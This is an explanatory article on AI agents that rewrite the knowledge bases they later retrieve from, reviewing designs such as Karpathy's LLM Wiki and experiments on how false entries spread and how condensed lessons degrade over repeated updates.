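# Governing AI agents that rewrite the knowledge bases they later rely on

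## What is an agent that rewrites its own knowledge base?

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps and uses tools. It searches the web, runs a program or opens a file, reads the result, and picks its next step. Many agents also have a knowledge base, or "store", a collection of texts that they search before answering or acting. The whole store rarely fits into the model's input, and including too much of it adds noise, as Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half*. So software picks the few entries that look most relevant to the task and places them in the input next to the question, a step called retrieval.

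In the most common arrangement, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), people supply the documents and the model only reads them. Some agents also write to the store they will later search, a practice called write-back. They save notes on finished tasks, lessons from failures, or whole encyclopedia-style pages. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) treats this as the classical difference between an agent's memory and RAG, but acknowledges that newer systems blur the line. An agent with write-back is partly its own source, so a mistake it saves can later come back as evidence that looks like everything else in the store.

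### One question through the loop

Hu and colleagues put the loop into a few equations. Let $M_t$ be the contents of the store at step $t$, $o_t$ what the agent observes, and $Q$ the task. Retrieval $R$ selects some text, $m_t = R(M_t, o_t, Q)$, and the agent acts on it: $a_t = \pi(o_t, m_t, Q)$, where $\pi$ stands for the model's way of choosing an action. The action leaves material behind, $\phi_t$, such as tool outputs, reasoning or the agent's verdict on its own work. A formation step $F$ extracts whatever might be useful later, and an evolution step $E$ fits it into the store:

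$$M_{t+1} = E(F(M_t, \phi_t))$$

The next retrieval reads from $M_{t+1}$, so what the agent reads shapes what it writes, which shapes what it reads next. The equations have no term for truth, so $F$ and $E$ test for it only if someone builds in a test.

Wen and Ku (2026) describe a run of this kind in *Knowledge Compounding*. They gave their system, Qing Claw, a manual of about 65,000 characters on OpenClaw, a framework for building agents, and let it write a small wiki from the manual. Then they asked it four questions. The first was who developed OpenClaw and what else that person had made, and the agent saved a page with its answer. The second asked again about the developer's other projects, and the agent answered from that page. For the third, Wen and Ku restarted the program and repeated the second question. This time the agent found the wiki insufficient, searched the web, and merged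 five new facts into its page on the developer, Peter Steinberger. The fourth question was what Steinberger had been doing before he joined OpenAI. The agent opened only the page it had just enlarged and answered without searching the web.

That last step is the purpose of write-back, and it saved work. But it also meant that the fourth answer relied entirely on the agent's own rewriting of some search results. If the agent had garbled a date while merging them, it would have repeated the error, and nothing in the run would have caught it. A less obvious problem is that the agent answered the second question from the store without searching further, although the search one question later found facts that the store lacked, including Steinberger's move to OpenAI. Qing Claw's instructions encourage this. When the system recalls a relevant wiki entry, they forbid a web search until the agent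 has consulted the wiki.

### What agents store, and how they change it

The simplest thing to store is a raw log, such as the transcript of a conversation, the output of a tool, or the list of actions in a task. Logs are faithful but long, so many systems then consolidate them, rewriting many records into a shorter summary, rule or lesson. A lesson is more general than the records behind it. Suppose an agent has three logs of a package failing to install, all from one old laptop. The lesson "this package does not install" is shorter and more useful than the logs, but it is false on every other machine. The survey *From Long Context to Selective Memory* (2026) lists the usual losses in consolidation as details, the order of events, and the conditions under which something was true.

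Wiki pages are a more ambitious kind of consolidation. Each page gathers what the agent has read about one person, project or idea and links to other pages. *Progressive Disclosure for LLM-Maintained Wiki Knowledge Bases* (2026) describes a real personal knowledge base of 709 pages that a language model maintains continuously.

An agent can change a store by adding an entry, rewriting one in place, merging several into one, or deleting. In many systems, a language model also makes this choice, following written instructions. The prompt in *Memory-R2* (2026) instructs the model to compare each new fact with related entries, then insert the fact if it is new, update an entry if the fact refines or corrects it, and delete an entry only if the fact proves it false, not merely out of date. An older system, Memory-R1, has nearly the same four options (add, update, delete, do nothing), but according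 to Huang and colleagues it also deletes entries that are merely outdated. The two closely related systems would therefore treat a customer's old address differently because of a phrase in their instructions.

Merging usually happens between tasks. In *MEMOIR* (2026), the agent answers from the best-scoring entries, traces which of them its answer drew on, updates their importance weights, and appends the new interaction to the store. From time to time, it also writes a single replacement for each cluster of similar entries. The replacement must pass two scored tests and be short enough, and it then inherits the highest importance weight of any entry it replaces. This is sensible if the merged text is right, but it also gives any error in that text the same high weight.

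Other builders use append-only stores, where the agent can add entries but never changes or removes them. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) describes deployed stores as usually append-only with a bounded window, so in practice the agent loses access to older entries. In a strictly append-only store, a false entry stays permanently, and the agent can at best outnumber it with correct entries or learn to ignore it. An agent that rewrites its store can delete or overwrite a false entry, but it can also do this to a true one, perhaps without a trace if nobody keeps the old versions.

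### Karpathy's LLM wiki

The best-known design of this sort comes from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who published a short text, *LLM Wiki* (2026), on 4 April 2026. It contains no software. Karpathy meant readers to paste it into their own agent and work out the details together with it. The design has three parts:

- The raw layer holds the articles, papers and data files that the user has collected. The agent may read these but never change them.
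- The wiki is a folder of text files that the agent writes and keeps up to date: summaries, pages on people and concepts, comparisons, an overview. The user reads them and rarely edits.
- The rules file, which Karpathy calls the schema, tells the agent how to lay out pages and what routine to follow.

There are also three operations. To *ingest* a source, the agent reads it, discusses the main points with the user, writes a summary page, revises related pages and the index, and adds a line to a log. One source may touch 10 to 15 pages. Karpathy prefers to ingest sources one at a time and check the updates, but allows for large batches with less supervision. In a *query*, the agent finds pages through the index, reads them and answers with citations, and it can save a good answer in the wiki as a new page. *Lint*, a programmers' term for an automatic check for sloppy code, here means a periodic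 check for contradictions between pages, claims outdated by newer sources, pages without links and topics without pages.

Ingesting a source adds a summary page, which is one step removed from that source. A filed answer is two steps removed, because the agent wrote it from wiki pages, and an answer that draws on a filed answer is three steps removed. The raw layer stays intact, so a page can always be checked against the original, but Karpathy's list for the lint pass does not include this check. In a June 2026 comment under Karpathy's text, a reader asked what stops hallucinations from slowly becoming the "ground truth" over many rounds of updates, and whether other builders were making their agents anchor claims in quotations from the raw files. One safeguard is that the wiki is a folder under version control, so the user can recover any earlier state that the agent committed.

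People took up the pattern quickly. Nous Research's *Karpathy's LLM Wiki* is a ready-made set of instructions that the company ships with its own agent. Another commenter under Karpathy's text runs a mail server and about 30 networked machines from some 7,500 such notes. The commenter treats the notes as the operational source of truth, so a false one could affect the machines as well as an answer. *From Prompts to Contracts* (2026) describes a more cautious version for businesses, in which the wiki pages give the model an overview, but only the sources, and claims that trace back to them, count as authoritative. Each generated page carries a notice with this rule.

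### Why people build such stores

Karpathy gives two reasons for having a language model maintain a wiki. First, a wiki keeps the connections between documents. With ordinary retrieval, if an answer needs five documents, the model has to find and connect the same fragments every time the question comes up. Second, people abandon wikis because the upkeep grows faster than the benefit, whereas a language model does not get bored of it.

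Some evidence suggests that the connections help. In *Retrieval as Reasoning*, Ming, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a wiki system they built at Tencent and tested on three sets of 500 questions, most of which require facts from several documents. The system beat the strongest rival on each set by 2.0 to 8.1 F1 points, where F1 is a score out of 100 for the overlap between an answer and the reference answer. It could also make up to 15 tool calls per question, more than its rivals could, so some of the gain may come from reading more.

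Cochran (2026), in *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki*, ran a smaller test with 13 questions on 24 research papers, and registered the predictions and scoring rules in advance. Two other language models marked the answers. On the only four questions that called for synthesis, the wiki scored 6.6 points higher out of 10 at connecting findings across papers. It also used about 21 times as many tokens per question (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and providers charge by the token). When Cochran let the retrieval system split a question into parts and search for each, the wiki lost most of its lead in synthesis. The cost result depends on the set-up. Cochran cites a study in which the wiki needed far less text per question than ordinary retrieval, but that system fetched wiki pages directly, whereas Cochran's agent browsed for up to 30 turns.

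Cochran also had two people check whether the cited evidence supported the claims in the answers. They found that it supported 78% of the sampled claims from ordinary retrieval and 78% or 86% of those from the wiki, depending on the checker. But the evidence cited for the wiki claims was a wiki page, and Cochran did not measure whether the page agreed with the original paper. For an agent that reads its own writing, that matters more than whether the page supports the answer.

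Wen and Ku report token use most fully. Their four questions took 47,000 tokens with the wiki, compared with an estimated 13,600 for ordinary retrieval and 305,000 for rereading the whole manual each time. The two questions that the agent answered directly from saved pages took 3,000 and 4,000 tokens, about the same as the 3,400 for an ordinary retrieval, and the other two took 12,000 and 28,000. The wiki also used more tokens than ordinary retrieval over a simulated month of ten questions a day, with 3.9 million against 1.0 million even when the questions kept returning to the same topics.

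Wen and Ku reply that a token count is the wrong measure. The 47,000 tokens also produced a page and five facts that later questions can use, so they propose treating part of the expense as an investment, much as American accounting rules have done with some software costs since 1985. They add that such a store, unlike a machine, gains value with age, which is the weakest part of their argument. An entry is an asset if it is true and stays true, and the experiment provides little evidence of that. It used one manual, one model and four questions, and although a human evaluator scored the answers for completeness and accuracy, the paper does not report the scores. The figures for the two alternatives are also mostly estimates from typical settings, though a measured retrieval run on a different document came within nine percent of the estimate. The experiment does show that the loop runs and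 roughly how many tokens it uses, but token counts cannot show whether a store gets better or worse as an agent keeps rewriting it.

### Fixed weights, changing text

This loop resembles model collapse, and people easily confuse the two. A language model consists of numerical weights, which training sets. Model collapse is what can happen when developers train new models on the output of earlier ones: over the generations rare cases drop out, and errors build up in the weights themselves. In the loop described here nobody retrains anything. The weights stay fixed, and only the text that the model reads changes. Hu and colleagues draw the same line between memory in a model's parameters and memory in separate units of text that people can inspect and edit. (Some agents do train their memories into the weights; they are a different case.)

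A false entry in a knowledge base takes effect the next time it is retrieved, without a training run, and has no effect until then. A person can find the false sentence in the file and delete it, which is not possible with a sentence that a model has absorbed in training. Wen and Ku count it as an advantage that plain text files remain after the model that wrote them is replaced, but this also means that the old model's errors stay in the files when a better model takes over.

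Most of the public record of programs that keep changing a shared body of text is on Wikipedia, and it is far longer than the public history of any agent's knowledge base. Wikipedia's first bot appeared in 2002. A bot is a program that edits under its own account, and its operator is the person who runs it and answers for it. Bots fix spelling, repair links and remove vandalism, and by 2013 one of them, Lsjbot, had created a million short articles across several language editions. Volunteers approve bots before they start work, and each page's public history shows which account made each change and when. The history also shows reverts, which are edits that undo another edit by restoring an earlier version of the page, so researchers can see which programs undid whose work and for how long. The comparison with agents is imperfect because most of these bots follow fixed rules and share their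 pages with many human editors, while an agent's private wiki may have a single reader.

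## How does one false entry spread through later answers?

An agent may ignore a false entry it retrieves, or repeat it in an answer. If the agent saves that answer, the store contains a second false entry, and later retrievals are more likely to return one. Whether false entries increase faster than true ones depends on how readily agents repeat what they read.

*Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, from September 2026, directly measures how one false entry spreads through later answers. Wenhui Chen and three colleagues at the University of Macau and South China University of Technology ran the agent's read-and-write loop 4,602 times under different conditions and logged what it read and wrote at each step.

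### The experiment

The team invented companies and gave each a figure, such as 68.91 million for "Baldrix Holdings". False records had one digit of the figure changed. No model could have learned the figure in training, so the agent could rely only on the store. The store started with ten records about the company, of which either one or nine were false. At each step, the software picked eight records at random, the agent used them to answer a plain question about the figure, and its answer went into the store as a new record. The store was append-only, so it held 160 records after 150 steps. The prompt contained no warning about errors.

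Most runs used five open-weight models with 8 to 27 billion parameters. The team called a run "captured" if at least half of the final records were false.

### When does the false share grow?

Let $n$ be the number of entries in the store, $f$ the fraction of them that are false, and $k$ the number of entries the agent reads before it answers. (The formulas only work if $n$ is the size of the store, although the paper's introduction describes it as the number of records retrieved per step.) The copy probability $\gamma(\varphi)$ is the chance that the agent writes a false entry when a fraction $\varphi$ of the entries it read are false. Averaging $\gamma(\varphi)$ over all the reads the agent might make gives $\gamma_{\text{eff}}(f)$, the overall chance that the next write is false.

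The store has $fn$ false entries before the write and, on average, $fn + \gamma_{\text{eff}}(f)$ after it, out of $n+1$. The expected change in the false share is therefore

$$\frac{fn + \gamma_{\text{eff}}(f)}{n+1} - f = \frac{\gamma_{\text{eff}}(f) - f}{n+1}.$$

For a large store, the team approximates this as a rate of change, $\dot f = (\gamma_{\text{eff}}(f) - f)/n$. The false share of the store, $f$, grows if the false share of the agent's new entries, $\gamma_{\text{eff}}(f)$, is higher. Each write changes $f$ less as the store size, $n$, increases.

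Now suppose that exactly one entry is false, so $f = 1/n$. The agent reads $k$ different entries at random, and the false one is among them with probability $k/n$. If the agent makes no errors of its own, the next write is false with probability $(k/n)\,\gamma(1/k)$. This exceeds $1/n$ when

$$\gamma(1/k) > \frac{1}{k}.$$

The threshold does not depend on the size of the store. An agent that randomly copied one of the $k$ entries it read would reproduce a lone false entry with probability $1/k$, which is exactly the threshold, so the false entry spreads if the agent is more likely to reproduce it than an average entry. The team's equation gives the same value when false entries are rare, for an agent that writes one entry per step to a store that never removes any. With eight entries per read, the threshold is 0.125.

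If an agent reads five entries at a time from a large store in which 5% are false, about 20% of its reads contain exactly one false entry ($5 \times 0.05 \times 0.95^4 = 0.204$). If it copies that entry with probability 0.3, these reads make about 6% of its writes false, so the false share of the store grows. With a copy probability of 0.1, they make only 2% of its writes false, and the share shrinks. At the threshold of 0.2, they make 4.1% false. To keep the share at 5%, the other 0.9 points would have to come from the 2% of reads that contain two or more false entries. The threshold becomes exact only as false entries become rare.

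The formula doesn't determine how many entries an agent should read. A larger $k$ lowers the threshold, but it also surrounds the false entry with more true ones, which probably makes the agent less likely to copy it. In the team's runs that started with one false entry in ten, none ended captured when the agent read one entry at a time, compared with 40% when it read two, 23% when it read four and 53% when it read eight.

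### Why runs end near one of two extremes

The copy probability rises steeply with the number of false records in a read. The table shows the team's measurements for 44 invented companies, in runs that started with nine of ten records false.

| Model | 1 of 8 false | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 | Captured runs, of 44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 3% | 3% | 10% | 93% | 100% | 30 |
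| Granite 4.1 8B | 1% | 27% | 59% | 86% | 100% | 31 |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 21% | 52% | 91% | 100% | 32 |
| Ministral 8B | 3% | 21% | 71% | 86% | 100% | 36 |
| Qwen3 8B | too few reads | 54% | 88% | 90% | 100% | 44 |

Gemma almost never copied the false figure when at least two of the eight records were true, and almost always copied it when only one was. So if a store is mostly false, Gemma reads mostly false records and writes more falsehoods, while a mostly true store becomes more accurate through the same process.

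The same threshold applies to a lone true entry in a false store. When one record in eight is true, the true share grows only if the agent writes the truth more than 12.5% of the time. In the table, Gemma, Phi-4 and Qwen3 fell short at 7%, 9% and 10%, and the other two models were just above the threshold at 14%. So a minority entry, whether true or false, tends to lose share or at best gain it slowly.

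The final shares of false records are distributed as one would expect from this. Of the 220 runs in the table, 173 ended with more than 51% of the records false and 39 with less than 31%. Only 8 fell in between, where an even spread would have put about 45. The average final share was 79%, but only 18 runs ended within ten points of it. The median, 98%, is more typical, with 150 runs within ten points of it. In a smaller set of runs where Gemma started with one false record in ten, the average was 46%, but no run ended between 31% and 51%. About half of those stores ended mostly clean and the other half mostly false, so the average alone would wrongly suggest that a typical store was half false.

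Having one right and one wrong figure does not by itself produce the two-way split. When the team replaced the model with a program that wrote the false figure 30% of the time regardless of what it read, 113 of 300 runs ended between 35% and 50% false, compared with only 7 of the 220 real runs. When the program instead used each model's measured copy probabilities, its predicted capture rate was within about nine percentage points of that model's actual rate. This worked only when the measurements covered many companies. With probabilities from just three, the program predicted that Gemma would end captured in 9% of runs, but the actual rate was 68%.

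Chance can settle the outcome very early. Two Gemma runs in the study both began with seven false records among the eight read. Gemma went on to write the truth 148 times out of 150 in the run where its first answer was true, and never wrote it in the run where its first answer was false. In the study's first 15 runs, whether the false share had risen or fallen after three steps predicted the outcome 12 times, and waiting until step 30 did not improve the prediction.

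The team has no full explanation for this. By its own equation, four of the five models should on average have cleaned up a store that was 90% false, but they usually ended captured. Part of the discrepancy probably arises because the equation approximates the eight records in each read as independent draws, so a read from a store with nine false records in ten could contain six false ones or fewer. The experiment drew eight different records out of ten, so every first read contained seven or eight false ones. With Gemma's rates from the table, the chance of a false first write is 80% under the equation but 94% under the exact calculation, which is above the starting share of 90%.

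### One false record in ten

When Gemma started with one false record in ten, 10 of 20 runs ended captured. The low rates in the first column of the table suggest that a single error should nearly always die out, but those runs started mostly false, so a read with only one false record usually came from a store that the agent had already largely cleaned.

The outcome depended heavily on the company and figure involved. In one set of runs on nine companies, all five models ended with mostly false stores on the same four companies and mostly true ones on the other five. The choice of company explained 69% of the variation in the final false share, while the choice of model explained only 14%. An average copy probability hides this variation, because an agent could be safely below the threshold on average and still repeat certain errors almost every time.

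### The ceiling

An append-only store can never become entirely false if it starts with a true entry. With nine false records out of ten and 150 false writes, the final share is

$$\frac{9 + 150}{10 + 150} = \frac{159}{160} = 0.9938.$$

Two of the first seven captured runs ended exactly at the ceiling, and two more ended one record short of it. The ceiling is lower for a store that starts with one false record, at 151/160 or about 94%, because nine true records remain.

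The surviving true record is of little use because the agent, which reads eight of the 160 records at a time, sees it in only one read in 20, alongside seven false ones. The truth is easier to recover when a smaller share of the store is false. The team built stores that were 90% false and asked four models each question eight times, with a fresh random read each time. A single answer was right 13–23% of the time, but at least one of the eight was right for 63–75% of the questions. A drop in accuracy on such a store therefore doesn't mean that the information is gone, but the user still has to work out which of the eight answers to believe.

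### Real facts and larger models

Invented companies are a hard case because the agent has no prior knowledge to check the store against. So the team repeated the experiment with 36 places and their capitals from Wikidata, a free public database of facts. The false records named a real capital, but the wrong one for that place. The team tested two of the five models, Granite and Ministral, in this version.

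The threshold correctly predicted whether the false share would rise or fall in 353 of the 360 runs that started with one false record in ten. But the team measured the copy probability in the same runs it was predicting, so the result confirms the arithmetic more than it shows an ability to forecast. The false share also fell in most of these runs. Only 19 stores ended captured, so someone who always predicted a fall could have been right as many as 341 times.

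The models repeated false records less often when they had their own knowledge of the subject. When all eight records gave the false figure for an invented company, the models always repeated it. When all eight gave the same kind of false answer about a real capital, the models repeated it 71% of the time for the third of the facts they knew least well and 41% of the time for the third they knew best. Among runs that started with nine false records in ten, 61 of 360 on capitals (17%) ended captured, compared with 67 of 88 (76%) for the same two models on invented companies.

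The results for the invented companies therefore greatly overstate the danger for general knowledge. But people mostly give agents a store for facts that no model learned in training, such as a customer's address or a server's settings, and for those facts the invented companies may give the better estimate of the danger.

The team also tested two larger commercial models on invented companies, again starting with nine false records in ten. It had predicted that fewer than half of the runs would end captured, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended captured in all 20 runs and GPT-4o in 14 of 20. Both are older models, but a smarter one would not obviously do better, because it is reasonable to believe nine records out of ten when they agree and there is no other evidence. The captures that started from a single false record are harder to justify.

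There is independent evidence that agents readily follow bad entries. In *The Compliance Trap*, Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026) gave web-browsing agents plausible but wrong advice, presented as a memory of past experience. Across five models, the agents followed it at the first opportunity in 63–72% of cases. In the two models whose later steps the researchers traced, only 7–15% of the runs that left their original course returned to it. For one model, a warning to verify the memory before acting reduced the damage by 17 percentage points, but it also reduced the benefit of good advice by 11. These figures cannot be compared directly with the threshold $1/k$, because the agents saw one memory with no other entries to contradict it, and they wrote nothing back. The 63–72% also comes from 77 tasks that the researchers picked because memory affected the outcome.

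### Four attempts to stop the spread

The team behind *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* tried four interventions, and wrote down its predictions before collecting the data.

The team started with nine false records in ten and added 15 records known to be true during a run. Runs ended captured 20% of the time when the true records came at the start, 33% when they were spread evenly, 40% when they came at the end, and 47% when none were added. The first three cases used the same number of true records, so only the timing can explain the difference between them. True records dilute the false ones more when they are added early. Adding 15 to a store with nine false records out of ten cuts the false share from 90% to 36%, but adding them to a store with 159 false records out of 160 only cuts it from 99% to 91%. The effect in the experiment was weaker than this because the early records arrived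 one step at a time, between the agent's own answers.

The ranking is more reliable than the percentages, which come from only three companies. With 44 companies and no added records, the capture rate was 79% rather than 47%. A much larger repeat with 45, 75 or 120 true records gave the same ranking each time. With 45 records, the final false share averaged 59% of its maximum when they came early and 77% when they came late. Early correction therefore helps, but even 45 early corrections left many of these stores mostly false.

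Here the software used a consistency check, a very simple admission check that stored an answer only if it agreed with the majority of the records the agent had just read. It helped all five models when one record in ten was false and harmed all five when nine in ten were. In the second case, every model ended with about 99% of its records false, including models that had sometimes cleaned up their stores without the check. An agent can only repair a mostly false store by writing entries that disagree with the majority, and the check rejected them. More elaborate checks that weigh other evidence may not have this problem, but the team did not test any.

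The team replaced one of the eight records with a line giving the agent's previous answer. In mostly true stores, this helped or made no difference for four of the five models, but the result did not hold for all three companies tested, and the team later downgraded the finding. In mostly false stores, one model did worse and the other four showed no clear change.

Provenance is the record of who or what wrote an entry, when, and from which sources. The team expected that marking each record with its origin would protect stores of mostly false records, but it did so for only two of the five models. One model's copy probability fell from 0.80 to 0.22, while another's rose from 0.31 to 0.58.

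In a further test, the team varied how well the labels matched the truth. Accurate labels helped, but labels assigned at random left an average of 86% of the records false. For all five models, random labels gave results closer to those with actively misleading labels than to those with accurate ones. This makes sense because an agent that reads true records writes true ones, so "written by the agent" does not by itself mean "probably wrong". Such a label helps only if the agent's own entries are less accurate than the rest. The experiment is less informative about another use of provenance, which is letting someone check the source.

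### What changes with realistic retrieval

In all these experiments, the software picked records at random. Real systems usually rank entries by relevance. A common method turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and picks the entries whose numbers are closest to the question's. When the team switched to this method, the share of captured runs fell from 53% to 3% when one record in ten was false at the start. When nine in ten were false, the share rose from 93% to 100%.

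The likely reason is that the ranking kept returning the same records. In a preliminary check, it picked an identical set of eight on 59 steps in a row, whereas random selection never repeated a set. The agent therefore hardly ever reads new answers, so they have little influence, and the store moves toward whichever side it started on. The ranking also could not favor the truth, because the question asks for a figure without containing it and so matches the true and false records about equally well. The team tested two more detailed explanations of the mechanism, and both failed.

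Removing duplicates may help a false entry spread, which should concern people who tidy their knowledge bases. In one variant of the test, the software also removed duplicates from the retrieved records, and 90% of runs ended captured even though only one record in ten was false at the start. Without duplicates, the agent sees one true figure and one false one, so the true figure no longer has the advantage of appearing more often. The test did not isolate this effect, because the software filled the remaining places with records about other companies, which may have contributed to the result.

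The $1/k$ threshold is a result about random retrieval. It describes the basic mechanism well, but it is not a reliable safety limit for a real system.

The team is unusually open about what else failed. Of the 87 entries in its scorecard, 37 are withdrawn claims, failed predictions, corrections, open questions or acknowledged limits. The team originally reported a correlation of 0.92 to 0.98 between a model's copy rate in the first few steps and how often it ended captured. With 44 companies instead of three, the correlation fell to between 0.31 and 0.80. The team withdrew its claim that interventions do most harm to the models that are best at cleaning up their own errors, because the predicted gap of 0.30 turned out to be 0.015. It also withdrew its explanation that runs are decided so early because single writes matter most while the store is small. Single writes do matter most then,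 but the resulting limit on later movement is too loose to rule out either outcome until step 49. Outsiders cannot yet check the predictions against the original files, because the team plans to release those files only after a journal or conference accepts the paper.

### Stores whose entries can be replaced

Everything so far assumes that entries stay forever. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoMeRL*, analyze the opposite case, a store with a fixed number of places whose contents the system keeps replacing. Suppose that at each step a good entry turns bad with probability $a$, and a bad one turns good with probability $b$. If $p$ is the share of bad entries, it stops changing when as many entries go bad as recover, so that $a(1-p) = bp$. This gives

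$$p = \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

If good entries go bad at a rate of $a = 2\%$ per step and bad entries recover at a rate of $b = 18\%$, the store settles at 10% bad entries, whether it started clean or entirely bad. A bad entry lasts $1/b$ steps on average, or about 5.6. Either halving $a$ or doubling $b$ brings the bad share down to about 5%. Yang and colleagues state the result as an upper limit, with $a$ as the highest possible rate of going bad and $b$ as the lowest possible rate of recovery.

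This is more hopeful than the append-only case, where early luck can permanently decide the outcome, but it depends on $a$ staying small. If an agent is more likely to write a bad entry after reading several, as the copy probabilities above suggest, then $a$ rises with the share of bad entries. Using the highest value of $a$ in the formula still gives a limit, but that value might be close to 1, which would make the limit useless. A store with replacement could also end up in one of two states, depending on where it starts.

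Yang and colleagues call an entry erroneous if it is useless but gets a high score, even if it contains no false statement. The system scores each entry by whether the agent succeeded at tasks when it had that entry in its input. Entries retrieved together share the credit, so a useless one can get a high score by appearing next to a good one.

Their own system, RoMeRL, keeps at most four records per task: the most efficient success, the first success after a failure, the most useful failure and the latest failure. After the first round of a set of command-line tasks, they blanked out the main content of 10% of the entries but kept the titles so that the agent would still retrieve them. After ten rounds, 0.15% of RoMeRL's entries were blank, compared with 1.02% in MemRL, a similar system that keeps every record. RoMeRL had replaced most of its blank entries within three rounds. MemRL showed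 a very simple form of the copying loop, in which an agent that retrieved a blank entry stored another with the same blank.

The test supports replacement, but a blank entry is much easier to outcompete than a plausible wrong figure. MemRL's 1% is also about what dilution alone would produce if every round added as many entries as the first. The researchers never measured $a$ or $b$, because that would require running tasks with and without each entry.

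Once an agent can overwrite true entries, or lose them while condensing several entries into one, the share of false entries can reach 100%.

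## Does a knowledge base improve or decay as an agent keeps rewriting it?

In most experiments, an agent's knowledge base helps at first and then becomes less helpful as the agent keeps rewriting it, though some designs keep much of the gain. These experiments usually count how many tasks the agent solves with the knowledge base, not how many entries are false. A rewrite can make the knowledge base less useful without adding anything false, by dropping a detail that a task needs.

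### Losing puzzles the model could already solve

In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) had agents condense records of successful work, or correct solutions, into lessons, so bad source material could not explain a bad knowledge base.

Their most controlled tests use puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, a set of visual reasoning problems. Each puzzle shows pairs of colored grids, and the model must write a program that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. A generator builds each puzzle by combining one of six rules for choosing objects (such as only those inside a frame) with one of seven ways to change them (such as mirroring), so the researchers always know which puzzles belong together.

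They took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without any memory. They fed these to the agent one at a time, with correct solutions, and had it update its lessons after each puzzle. After ten rounds of this, GPT-5.4 solved only 10 of the 19 (52.6%) with its lessons in the input. When it condensed all the solutions together in one update, it still solved all or nearly all of them, even after 50 rounds. (The paper's abstract gives a failure rate of 54%, but 9 failures out of 19 make 47%.)

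The fall from 100% probably overstates the damage. Zhang and colleagues picked these puzzles because GPT-5.4 had solved them, and a model that sometimes fails a puzzle will do worse on a second try whatever its memory contains. In ten repeats of the experiment, accuracy averaged 55.8% with one update per puzzle and 70.0% with a single update for all of them. This 14-point gap is a better estimate of the harm from piecemeal rewriting.

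A larger test gave a similar result. On 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved at least half the time without memory, its average accuracy fell from 58.5% without memory to 55.1% after one round of rewriting and 38.5% after ten. By then, it failed 13 puzzles in all ten runs.

The damage often follows an initial improvement. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, scores rose until about the 20th update and then declined through the 100th, sometimes falling below the score without memory. In WebShop, a simulated online store, an agent succeeded on 64% of tasks with lessons from 8 examples, but on only 20% with lessons from 128, no better than without memory. Input length does not explain the decline, since accuracy changed by less than four points when the team padded the input with unrelated puzzles to about 790,000 tokens.

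### Which step does the damage?

Zhang and colleagues restricted what GPT-5.4 could do with its lessons to separate the parts of an update. The table shows the model's accuracy on new puzzles of the same six kinds after 400 updates.

| What the store allowed | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No memory at all | 38.6% |
| Adding, deleting and rewriting lessons | 43.2% |
| Only adding lessons, with earlier ones in view | 50.0% |
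| Adding and deleting lessons, but not rewriting them | 64.0% |
| Only adding lessons, with earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keeping the raw solutions, with no lessons | 76.6% |

The agent did slightly better with even the worst of these stores than with no memory. But banning rewriting while still allowing deletion raised its accuracy by about 21 points. Deletion seems to help, since the agent did better when it could add and delete than when it could only add.

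Hiding the earlier lessons while the agent wrote new ones had an effect of similar size, raising accuracy from 50.0% to 70.0%. This suggests that an imperfect lesson distorts the ones written after it, much as false records lead to more false records in the copying loop. But hiding them is impractical. When the agent processed eight puzzles per update, it did no better with the old lessons hidden, and it wrote almost five times as many new ones, until the lessons no longer fit into its input.

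Zhang and colleagues attribute the remaining gap, between 70.0% and 76.6%, to details lost when the agent first condenses a solution. This is less certain, because the storage format may account for most of the gap: raw solutions scored 76.6% when stored as program code but 70.4% when stored as ordinary prose. The three middle rows of restricted updates also appear to be single runs on 50 puzzles, so differences of six or seven points may be due to chance, though differences of 20 points are probably real.

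How often the agent rewrites also matters. When it had to condense 32 puzzles at a time instead of one, it solved 56.2% after the first 100 puzzles and 59.0% after 400, with no lasting decline. Letting the agent decide when to condense made no consistent difference. In the ten-run repeats, it raised accuracy from 43.2% to 49.0% with single puzzles but lowered it from 47.8% to 39.8% with batches of eight. These results don't match the paper's abstract, which credits this freedom with doubling accuracy.

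### Three ways a lesson goes wrong

One cause is that agents write lessons from experiences that have little in common, so the lessons fit none of them well. Agents that had to condense every batch of eight puzzles often mixed puzzles with different rules. They could tell the kinds apart, because an agent that was free to keep raw solutions eventually held clean examples of all six kinds. But that agent needed 71 updates, or 568 puzzles, to get there, and by then the agents that had to condense had written many lessons.

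Another is that a lesson loses its conditions of use, like the lesson about the package that failed to install on one old laptop. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, lessons for putting an object somewhere interfered with lessons for cleaning it first, and vice versa. More condensing made the interference worse. In a sequence of 15 ScienceWorld tasks, the researchers compared one store shared across all tasks so far with a fresh store for each task. By a language model's ratings, overgeneralized entries accumulated about five times as fast in the shared store, and useless entries about 20 times as fast.

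Finally, lessons can overfit, meaning that they describe particular examples too closely. When the agent repeatedly saw one kind of puzzle, its lessons kept working on those exact puzzles but failed on simple variations. Overfitting is nearly the opposite of losing a condition, so telling the agent to write more general or more specific lessons would fix one fault but risk causing the other.

A single bad lesson can noticeably worsen an agent's performance. Zhang and colleagues improved one WebShop agent by deleting a stored procedure that had led it to keep clicking to the next page of results instead of buying anything. They also used a program to search for a better prompt for the 19 puzzles. The best prompt raised accuracy from 47.9% to 66.3%, largely by instructing the model to treat stored lessons as tentative hints and ignore any that conflicted with its own reasoning.

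### Agents that manage their own store

A capable agent might avoid these mistakes if it had full control of its notes. Zhang and colleagues gave four models a general-purpose coding agent, OpenCode, which let the models inspect, revise and delete their notes as they liked. The table shows accuracy on 50 puzzles.

| Model | No memory | Best score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
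| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

According to the paper's summary, every model's final score was at or below its score without memory, but Claude Sonnet 5 ended eight points above its score without memory. GLM 5.2 ended where it began, and the other two models ended ten points lower.

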